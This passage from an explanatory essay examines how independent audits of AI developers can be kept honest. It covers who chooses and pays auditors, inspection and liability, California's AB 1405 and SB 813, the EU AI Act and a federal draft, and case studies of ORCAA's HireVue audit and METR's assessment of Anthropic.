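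Before the financial crisis of 2008, the credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to many mortgage investments that later failed. DeAngelo's argument implies that the agencies should have been reliable, because they were large and had valuable reputations. A few large AI audit firms could fail in the same way if developers choose their own auditors.

The reforms that followed left the choice of agency with the issuer. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the main agencies to charge in advance, so issuers could no longer avoid the fee by rejecting an unwelcome rating. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to issuers of certain investments, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it.

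Charging investors again would also be difficult. According to one common explanation, the rating agencies stopped doing so because photocopiers let investors share ratings that only some had bought. Hospitals that jointly paid for an audit of an AI model would face the same problem if they published the report, because other hospitals could read it for free.

### Why such reforms are rare

Duflo and colleagues believed in 2013 that auditees hired their auditors in every third-party audit market. Moore and colleagues argue that this arrangement lasts for political reasons. Audit firms have a lot to gain from keeping it, while millions of people would each gain only a little from changing it. After a scandal, the public notices and politicians pass a law, but the firms try to influence its details once the public has lost interest.

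In 2000, the SEC proposed to stop audit firms from selling their clients several other services. The firms lobbied against it, and 46 members of Congress called or wrote to the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, to question the plan. The SEC settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors. Levitt later called this compromise the biggest mistake of his time there. AI audit firms are still small, so it may be easier to set strict terms now than after they have built large businesses on lenient ones.

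### Remedies for a market with few developers

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the auditee, including industry levies, funds run by regulators, and payment by insurers or business customers. They do not yet recommend any because there is so little evidence on how well they work. The table shows who would have power over the auditor under the main proposals.

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Can the developer dismiss the auditor? |
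|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund or the developer | All developers | Only if it made the choice |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The developer or a fund, at a fixed rate | No |
| Fixed term, then a new firm | The developer | The developer | Not during the term |
| Cooling-off period for staff | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Insurer as client | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Only by changing insurer |
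| Business customers as clients | The customers | The customers | No, but it can refuse access |

Money for a pooled fund is easy to collect when an industry has only six companies. Contributions must be compulsory, or a developer could stop paying after a bad report. The fund could be small relative to the industry's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people outside the developers worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Employing 300 people at $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, or 0.15 percent of revenue for an industry that earned $100 billion. But the fund would do little to make auditors independent if each developer still picked its own.

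Having a regulator assign the auditor deals with that problem directly. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because dozens of firms could do the job. In frontier AI there may be five or six qualified auditors, and some of them will already be the developer's consultants or customers. A regulator would do better to exclude these, choose among the rest and publish its reasons. It should also appoint the auditor for several years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. The main danger is that the auditor will try to please the regulator instead of the developer. A government that wanted to help a favoured developer could appoint a lenient firm, so the power to appoint should belong to a body that ministers cannot easily direct.

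Rotation is less promising. Moore and colleagues propose that an auditor serve a term of perhaps five years, during which the client may not dismiss it, and then be replaced by another firm. The fixed term is the more valuable part, because it removes the threat of dismissal for most of that time. They admit that the evidence on making clients change firms is mixed. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, and the EU's limit for auditors of large platforms is ten years. In a small market, a firm whose term at OpenAI was ending would look for work at Anthropic or Google, and both would know how strict it had been. It would also bring detailed knowledge of OpenAI's secrets. Changing the lead auditor within the firm would bring a new perspective with less of this risk.

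Even if a developer cannot dismiss its auditor, an evaluator may be lenient in the hope of a better-paid job with the developer. Cooling-off periods address this motive. Moore and colleagues would ban everyone who works on an audit from taking a job with the client. Accountants lose little from such a ban, because thousands of other companies need them. In AI, it could deter skilled people from working as auditors or government testers. A ban of a year or two on joining a developer the evaluator has audited, with some pay for those who have no other work, would be easier to accept.

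### Insurers as clients

The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed in 2002 that companies buy insurance against lawsuits over false accounts, and that the insurers hire the auditors. Moore and colleagues describe the plan as a way to achieve independence with less regulation. An insurer that relied on an audit that wrongly cleared a company would charge too little and then have to pay the claims, so it would want an accurate auditor. Customers could also compare premiums without seeing the audits, and ask why one AI developer had to pay three times as much as a similar rival.

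Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for audits on similar grounds. Two of that paper's authors work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would benefit if the idea caught on. AIUC combines insurance with certification under AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. The joint product with American accountants that Desai praises uses the same standard. AIUC's arrangement is not quite Ronen's plan, because a company that wants the certificate is still AIUC's customer. A buyer should ask who pays if a certified agent causes damage. If AIUC bears a large share of the loss, a careless certificate will cost it money. If other insurers bear the loss and AIUC earns fees for each certificate, its incentives are closer to those of an ordinary hired firm.

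Insurance is better suited to companies that use AI agents than to the developers of frontier models. Thousands of companies may use agents for similar jobs, so insurers can learn which safeguards work from many small claims. There are too few frontier developers for insurers to learn this way, and the worst accidents have never happened. One faulty model could also lead thousands of its users to file claims at once.

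If a policy covers up to $500 million, an accident that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $500 million. The insurer's auditors would therefore have little financial reason to study what makes the larger accident more likely. A developer could also look for a lenient insurer or go without insurance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require developers that sell to them to have explicit cover for AI risks, which would make it harder to go without insurance but no harder to look for a lenient insurer.

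### What a legislature or a developer could do

Raji and colleagues treat selection, payment and rotation as parts of a single design, and the measures in the Gujarat reform also worked together. For half a dozen frontier developers, a legislature could have an independent public body appoint each auditor for about four years and pay it a fixed fee from a compulsory levy. Only that body could dismiss the auditor, and only for misconduct or bad work. A second team should repeat about a fifth of the tests in every audit without notice, because checking only one audit in five, as a literal copy of Gujarat might suggest, would leave most developers unchecked in any year.

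Developers could adopt some of this without a law. Those that have promised to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 could let the independent board committee in the White House accord choose the firm. They could sign a contract for several years, give up the right to end it early over an unwelcome finding, and agree to publish the reasons if the auditor leaves. Managers could then no longer dismiss the auditor examining their work, but q would not fall to zero, because the directors would still be responsible for the company's success.

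## Who checks the auditors

An auditor that no developer can dismiss is free to report honestly, but also to do careless work. Governments and professional bodies have six main tools for catching careless audits, in rough order of strength: disclosure, registration, accreditation, licensing, inspection of finished audits, and liability.

### From disclosure to licensing

With disclosure, the auditor or the auditee publishes facts such as who paid for the audit, and readers do the checking. Since 2017, for example, American audit firms have had to name the partner who led each listed company's audit, so an investor can find out whether that partner also approved the accounts of a company that later collapsed. Disclosure can reveal an auditor's ties to the auditee or a bad record, but it can't show whether an audit was done badly.

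Registration means a public body keeps a list of auditors and can remove firms from it. Outsiders can then see who is in business and where to complain. New York City has no such register for auditors of hiring tools. But registering may take little more than a form and a fee. The accounting firm BF Borgers was on the American register when the SEC shut it down in May 2024. According to the SEC, the firm had ignored auditing standards in work that went into more than 1,500 company filings, and had invented records of planning meetings.

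Accreditation bodies such as Britain's UKAS and Germany's DAkkS assess certifiers by reading their procedures, checking their staff's qualifications and watching some of their audits. For AI, they can use ISO/IEC 42006, a July 2025 standard for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 adds to an older standard for certifiers of all kinds by requiring that the audit team understand AI and that the certifier allow enough days for the work. Under the older standard, a certifier that has advised a company on its management system must wait two years before certifying it.

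Accreditation can keep out incompetent certifiers, but it is weak evidence about any single audit because the accreditation body observes only a few. Certifiers also pay the body that accredits them. They have little chance to shop around in the EU, where each country has only one accreditation body, but several compete in the United States. A certifier can usually work without accreditation, so buyers have to check for it. Even an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers management rather than results. The certifier might confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its diagnostic tool on both women and men, without confirming that the tool works equally well for both.

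Under licensing, firms need a government's permission to do the work, so a firm that loses its licence loses its business. This keeps out firms that cannot meet the conditions, but licensed firms still compete for customers. Raji and colleagues describe research on private garages that test cars' emissions. Owners were less likely to return to a garage that had failed their car, and garages with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Licensing does little to reduce this pressure unless someone checks the garages' results.

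### Inspecting finished audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, checks the results of audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the team. If the auditors accepted a company's estimate of its bad debts, for example, the inspectors look for evidence that the auditors tested it. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so audit firms cannot punish it by withholding money.

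The inspectors concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The share was lower for the Big Four firms in the United States, at 26 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024.

These rates do not mean that 39 percent of company accounts were wrong, because an auditor with too little evidence may still have reached the right conclusion, and inspectors deliberately choose many difficult audits. But the firms worked in a profession with long-established standards and signed all these opinions knowing that an inspector might read the file. AI auditors have neither detailed standards nor inspectors, so they could easily do worse.

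There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study of auditors whose clients were mostly foreign companies listed on American exchanges, which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. Differences between countries may explain part of this gap, since a government that keeps foreign inspectors out may also supervise its auditors loosely.

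The board's reports name the audit firm but not the client, so an investor cannot tell whether a deficient audit was of a company she owns shares in. The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Inspectors review an audit after the auditor has signed the opinion, when investors may already have relied on it.

Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The lists came from former board employees whom KPMG had hired and from a board employee who wanted a job there. KPMG's staff then reviewed those audits again. The firm paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI or to inspect its auditors, so moves between the two jobs would be hard to avoid.

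### Suing the auditor

Liability lets people who were harmed make the auditor pay. It can apply to failures that every other check missed, but only after the harm is done. It can also be slow, as the case of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, shows.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified PIP's quality system as its notified body from 1997. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone unapproved for medical use, and its staff hid the silicone before the auditors came. TÜV did not test the implants or check PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company bought far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. More than 300,000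 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV, which said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim that year, but in a different case in 2020 it accepted that a certifier could owe patients compensation. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV had been negligent.

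That was 11 years after the fraud came to light, and a penalty that late does little to deter careless work. The outcome also depended on what the law required of the auditor. A court will find it hard to call an auditor negligent for skipping a test that no standard requires, and AI auditing has few detailed standards.

The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to visit each manufacturer without notice at least once every five years and test samples of its products. Raji and colleagues cite a study that supports surprise visits. Patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during periods when inspectors came. An AI developer that knows when its auditors are coming could similarly prepare, for example by running the risk reviews it had skipped.

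### California's register of auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and their full texts are in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 sets up a public register by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a firm that only measures how well a model can hack would probably not have to register.

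This has the legal force of a licence but involves little screening, and nobody tests whether a firm can do the work. The firm sends the state its name, certifications, a description of itself in at most 500 words, and its audit procedures, from which it may redact trade secrets.

The law bars registered auditors from auditing their own work or having a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such a relationship. Their reports must list what they could not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. They must keep their records for ten years, which would help a later investigator.

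An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit. Legislators dropped that ban, and the final law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after finishing. The draft also barred auditors from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law narrows this rule, forbidding a firm to assign someone to an audit if, during those 12 months, they had material responsibility at the auditee for the subject of the audit.

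Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they follow their own profession's code, which more often lets a firm manage a conflict with safeguards. If the state concludes that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

The main weakness is that the state may investigate an auditor only after someone complains, and it does not inspect finished audits. The auditor doesn't have to give its report to anyone but the auditee, which is unlikely to complain that an audit was too lenient. The best source of complaints may be the auditor's staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. If the state finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor a chance to correct the problem.

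There may also be little for registered auditors to do at first. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits. Legislators had removed one from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. The committee thought a letter from business groups might explain why such proposals kept failing. The groups wanted auditors to be certified professionals who face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct or negligence, and called the existing supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". They had a point, but an industry can also delay audits for a long time by insisting on a mature profession first. AB 1405 partly removes that excuse.

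### SB 813 and regulatory markets

SB 813 creates a higher status for some auditors, that of independent verification organisation (IVO). By 1 January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may take a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. Each year it must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. Nobody has to hire an IVO, so designation is closer to accreditation than to a licence. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also describes the framework as voluntary.

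The idea goes back to "regulatory markets", which the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2019. Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In their scheme, a government sets a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every car company must hire one of them but may choose which. The private regulators write the detailed rules and compete to find the cheapest way of reaching the goal. The government measures the results and takes away the licence of any regulator that misses the goal.

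Competition between private regulators can produce better methods only if the government can tell which regulators are failing. The government can judge a regulator of car safety by counting accidents, but it can't count AI catastrophes that have not happened. A lenient regulator of frontier AI might therefore look as successful as a strict one for years, and would probably attract more customers.

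McNerney's first version of SB 813 was closer to this scheme. The attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone who then sued, the defendant could have used the certificate as a defence. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove.

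The case for such a shield is that developers need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. But it would have made a certificate very valuable to developers, giving them more reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the earlier version, an injured person could have lost even with proof that the developer was careless. Under the later version, she would have had to disprove the presumption with evidence held mostly by the developer. A shield would also have weakened one of the few checks on certifiers, because lawsuits bring out documents that can expose a bad audit. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it.

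Other states may copy parts of this. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law for AI auditors. TechNet, a trade association, told the California committee that Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own versions, and warned of incompatible rules. If the rules are incompatible, a developer could need different auditors for the same controls in different states.

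### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires outside audits for only some high-risk systems. For most of the "high-risk" uses it lists, including tools for ranking job applicants, marking exams and judging whether people can repay a loan, the developer assesses its own system before selling it, which is a first-party audit. The developer of a biometric system, such as one for facial recognition, may do the same if it follows the official European standards, but must otherwise use a notified body. An AI system that is part of a product such as a medical device goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which are outside these procedures.

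In 2026 the EU postponed these rules by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

A national authority must approve each notified body, monitor it, and restrict or withdraw its status if it stops meeting the conditions. The body may not help to design the systems it assesses or advise their developers. But the developer still chooses and pays it, as PIP did with TÜV. The Act therefore depends heavily on how well national authorities monitor notified bodies. Self-assessed systems depend on other national authorities, which can check them after they are on sale.

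### The federal draft

In June 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would use more of the six tools than any of the rules above. The federal AI center would license IVOs, and every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one to audit it every six months.

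An IVO would send its report directly to the center, and would have to file another within seven days of learning that an earlier finding no longer held. As a form of inspection, the center could order another audit to reproduce or validate the findings. The center would have to revoke an IVO's licence if, among other things, the IVO departed seriously from its approved methods or lost its independence from the AI industry. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the center, about ten times its current funding.

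The IVO would also have to judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, while an auditor in Illinois mainly checks compliance. Under the draft, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of thousands of deaths, and it is odd to leave that judgement to a private firm the developer selects.

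The draft's most questionable provision limits auditors' liability. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would need "clear and convincing evidence", and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work, because one lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt them. But the draft would completely protect an auditor that was merely careless. A cap on damages of several times the audit fee would still give auditors a financial reason to be careful.

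The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which might include the audit requirement in Illinois. The audits would start a year after enactment, and the section would expire two years later, leaving time for about five audits of each developer.

| Rule | Who may do the audits? | Who checks competence first? | Does anyone inspect finished audits? | Can an injured person sue the auditor? |
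|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Nobody | Only after a complaint | No special rule |
| SB 813 | Anyone, since using an IVO is optional | The state agency, for IVOs | No routine inspection | No special rule |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Anyone, since accreditation is usually optional | The accreditation body | The accreditation body, for a sample | Depends on national law |
| EU AI Act | The developer or a notified body | A national authority, for notified bodies | A national authority monitors notified bodies | Depends on national law |
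| Federal draft | Licensed IVOs | The federal center | The center receives every report and can order a repeat | Only for wilful misconduct |

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Baeza Garcia reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that they drew it from the larger draft. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte says the bill's requirements, including independent audits, depend on a developer's size. The House referred the bill to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

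In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and contemporaneous records, which are made as events happen. Without them, he says, oversight begins too late. If engineers drop a worrying test in March and the auditors arrive in September, the auditors may have only the engineers' later explanation to go on. An inspector checking the auditors' work a year later would have even less.

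### An oversight board for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues proposed a fuller system in 2022. They compared audits across fields and found that wherever the auditee chooses and pays its auditor, some body accredits the auditors. They wanted at least accreditation for AI auditors, and preferably a regulator or accreditation body that chooses the auditor, or a central fund that pays it. They warned that a third-party audit may be no better than a first-party one if the auditee selects the auditor and decides what it may see, and the findings have few consequences.

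They also proposed an oversight board for AI auditors, modeled on the PCAOB and housed in a public agency or set up as a separate institution. The board would set the standards and expected scope of audits and discipline auditors who broke the rules. It could also decide whether auditors must rotate and whether they may sell the auditee other services. California's agency will do some of this for IVOs, but without the regular inspections that make the PCAOB effective.

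Raji and colleagues' other main proposal is a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help regulators decide what to audit. Complaints about American nursing homes predicted how well the homes would do at later inspections. But Raji and colleagues also cite evidence that residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods report fewer street problems to city hotlines. A regulator that relied only on complaints would therefore overlook some of the people whom algorithms harm most, so it should also choose some audits at random.

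A board for frontier AI could be much smaller than the PCAOB, whose budget was about $400 million in 2025. Because there are only half a dozen large developers, the board could inspect part of every audit instead of inspecting only a sample of audits.

### Where the chain should stop

If auditors need inspectors, those inspectors arguably need inspectors too. The SEC oversees the PCAOB, and Congress oversees the SEC. Accreditation bodies avoid an endless chain of inspectors by reviewing one another.

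Each added layer of checking has less evidence to work with. An auditor might spend ten weeks at a developer, reading documents and interviewing engineers. An inspector might then spend a week reviewing the auditor's files. Anyone checking the inspector would see only a summary of those files and would have little chance of noticing that the developer had hidden something.

The chain should therefore stop at one public inspector above the auditors, provided the inspector earns nothing from the firms it inspects, publishes its findings about named auditors, and answers to a legislature and the courts. A national audit office could occasionally repeat a few of the inspector's checks, as the New York State Comptroller did with New York City's. Publication matters more than another layer because it lets people outside the chain examine any part of it. Surgeons noticed that PIP's implants were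 rupturing, and university researchers found many of the faults in New York's hiring audits.

The inspector at the top also needs protection from the industry's political allies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and hand its work to the SEC. The board survived because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the plan did not belong in a budget bill.

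## How to judge a claim that an AI system was independently audited

No public inspector yet checks the work of frontier AI auditors, so people who rely on an audit have to judge it themselves. Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a tool that turns doctors' conversations with patients into notes, and advertises it as "independently audited". The hospital's buyer can check this claim in six steps, most of which require more patience than technical knowledge.

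### Six steps for a buyer

A hospital buyer should start by asking for the audit report. A logo or press release is no substitute, because the vendor chose the wording, and news articles often repeat it. The report should give the auditor's name, the dates of the work and the version of the tool. If the vendor won't share the report, the buyer should treat the claim as the vendor's own opinion. If the vendor shares it only under a non-disclosure agreement, the buyer can read it but may be unable to discuss it with other hospitals or an outside expert.

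Next, the buyer should write down what the auditor examined and which criteria it used, and compare this with the advertisement. For example, the auditor may have tested an older version on English-speaking adults in one clinic, while the vendor advertises all its products as audited. A claim broader than the audit is a warning sign, as are criteria that the vendor wrote itself or that the report doesn't state. If the auditor examined only some of the vendor's models, the buyer should find out who chose them. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* recommends a random sample, so that the vendor can't submit only its best work.

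The third step is to ask who chose the auditor, who paid it, who governs it and who received the full report. A public register of auditors, where one exists, may help answer some of these questions. Brookings adds that the client should pay before it sees the results and have no other financial relationship with the auditor. Few audits will meet all these conditions. If the vendor chose and paid the auditor, the buyer can still put some trust in unfavourable findings, since the auditor had a reason to leave them out, but should want more evidence for favourable ones. It is a bad sign if the auditor also sells the vendor other services or if the vendor will not answer these questions.

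To judge the auditor's access, she can ask, for each main conclusion, what the auditor would have needed to see to find out it was wrong. For example, the tool might leave out things that patients with strong accents say. An auditor could find this by comparing recordings of these patients with the tool's notes, but not by reading the vendor's description of its own tests. Phrases such as "the company confirmed" show where the auditor took the vendor's word.

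The buyer should then find out who had editorial control. A vendor may reasonably read a draft and correct factual errors, but the power to rewrite conclusions, remove evidence or stop publication is more worrying. A good report describes each important removal and explains whether any conclusion depends on the missing material. If the report doesn't mention removals, a reader cannot tell whether the most damaging findings were cut.

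Last, she should check what the vendor did about the findings. The best evidence is a list of faults with a date for each repair and confirmation from someone outside the company. If repairs are still only planned a year later, that suggests the vendor cared more about having an audit than about fixing the faults. Some vendors may credit an audit with changes they made before it.

### What each assurance level allows a reader to conclude

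Even an honest report can justify only as much confidence as the auditor's work supports. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The table shows what each level would mean for a developer's claim that its filters stop people from getting help with biological weapons.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude about the filters | Status in January 2026 |
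|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | They worked in the auditor's tests, if the company's information was accurate | Best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Internal records support the claim too, though the company could have hidden contrary evidence | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
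| AAL-3 | Takes fewer things for granted and covers all the relevant systems, procedures and risks | The auditor has also looked for less obvious gaps, such as staff who can use the model without filters | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The claim holds even if the company tried to mislead the auditor | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how sure a reader can be of the findings, so a high level does not mean the model is safe. A developer can fail an AAL-2 audit, and readers could be more sure of that failure than of another developer's pass at AAL-1. If a developer advertises one of the top two levels, a reader should ask how its auditor reached that level, which specialists considered infeasible in January 2026.

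Brundage and colleagues combine the levels with safeguards for independence. They want standard contract terms, cooling-off periods and disclosure of auditors' financial ties. Auditors could also choose their own measures and criteria, instead of only confirming results from tests the company selected, and could change the scope if they found something unexpected. A reader can look for signs of each safeguard in an audit report. If the auditor used only the company's own tests, for example, it may not have looked for the faults those tests miss.

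Several people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI. They would benefit from more demand for audits, although strict independence rules would restrict them too.

### HireVue and the audit by O'Neil's firm

In 2020 HireVue hired Cathy O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, to audit one type of job assessment, a ready-made test for early-career candidates. Algorithms scored candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability, based on their recorded answers and their performance in games. In the case ORCAA studied, the employer interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

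HireVue announced the audit's results in January 2021. Its press release linked to the report, but according to Brookings the company put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Many people therefore probably knew the audit only from HireVue's description or from articles such as SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, which repeated HireVue's quotation from the report. Anyone can now read a copy of the report on HireVue's website and compare it with the company's description.

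ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) gives as its main finding that "the assessments" it studied "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". When HireVue (2021) quoted this sentence, it replaced "the" with its own name, so the finding seemed to cover HireVue's assessments in general. HireVue mentioned that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but called it "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It had encouraged HireVue to choose a difficult case because hard cases teach more. ORCAA also stated that the audit was not comprehensive and did not cover the custom assessments HireVue builds for particular clients, such as those that predict how much a candidate would sell.

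An article that Low (2021) reposted on his blog accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing". HireVue left out the part of the sentence in which ORCAA said it had found no operational risks for clients, which was also favourable. The worse distortion was that HireVue overstated the audit's scope, which a reader could notice only by opening the report.

The audit's criteria were also narrower than a job applicant might assume. One was the four-fifths rule, which New York's auditors also use. Another was whether the algorithm predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or standard psychometric tests would have given. If those reviewers marked people down for an accent, an algorithm that accurately copied them would still do well on this criterion. Neither criterion measures whether people with high scores do the job well.

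HireVue chose and paid ORCAA. It also said, in the press release announcing the results, that the two companies would go on working together, so ORCAA had the prospect of more work. ORCAA ended its report by praising HireVue, writing that a voluntary audit was evidence that the company "cares about issues of fairness and bias", which may be true but was not something ORCAA had audited.

The audit's greatest weakness was limited access. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. But according to Brookings, it based its verdict on HireVue's documents and did not analyse the company's data or test its models. ORCAA explains how HireVue calculates impact ratios, using an example in which 75 percent of men and 70 percent of women pass, but it gives no ratio for any real group of candidates.

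Brookings contrasts the HireVue work with the audit of pymetrics. The pymetrics auditors examined source code and data for seven models, some of which they picked at random, and received their grant before the company saw their results. Having several pymetrics employees as co-authors was a problem, but readers could learn much more about how the auditors reached their conclusions. Brookings suggests that under clear standards the HireVue work might count only as a "case study or review".

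ORCAA does not say in its report whether HireVue could edit the text. The most useful part of the report is a detailed list of HireVue's repairs, with a status for each. HireVue's software had been setting aside about 5 percent of videos for a person to score, mostly because they contained too little speech. The audit prompted an analysis, which found that this happened more to some ethnic groups than others. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a major cause. HireVue then let the algorithm score these answers, which closed the gap in how often a person had to do the scoring. ORCAA gives no figures on whether candidates who gave those answers scored better or worse as a result.

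ORCAA also admits that it accepted HireVue's assurances about the repairs without checking them. Some of the repairs were unrelated to the audit. Fortune (2021) reported the audit together with HireVue's decision to stop analysing candidates' faces, but both HireVue and ORCAA say that change began before the audit.

A careful reader could reasonably conclude that, according to HireVue's own documents, one type of assessment met a legal standard in 2020. That conclusion has some value for an employer who uses that assessment, but it is much less than HireVue's press release implied, as ORCAA's caveats alone show.

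### METR's access to Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI models do much of the work of building better models, models could improve faster than people can check whether they are safe. METR does not call the assessment an audit, but newspaper readers may treat it as one, and the same six steps apply.

METR published its report on its own website. Anthropic agreed to the work and gave METR free use of its models, but did not pay for the work. Donors fund METR. Its independence is limited mainly because Anthropic controls METR's access.

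That access was unusually deep. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. But Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

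METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and answers that people can check. METR also wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but left out the limit to well-specified tasks. HireVue widened a finding in its own favour, but journalists often widen findings when summarising them, without that motive.

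The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the company's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

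Readers can check this reasoning fairly well because METR published the range as well as the headline figure. But the estimate is not an audit in ISO's sense, because it doesn't measure Anthropic against a requirement. METR came closer to an audit in a companion piece that compared Anthropic's models with a threshold the company had set for itself.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic's risk report

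Anthropic regularly publishes redacted reports on the risks of its models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed it.

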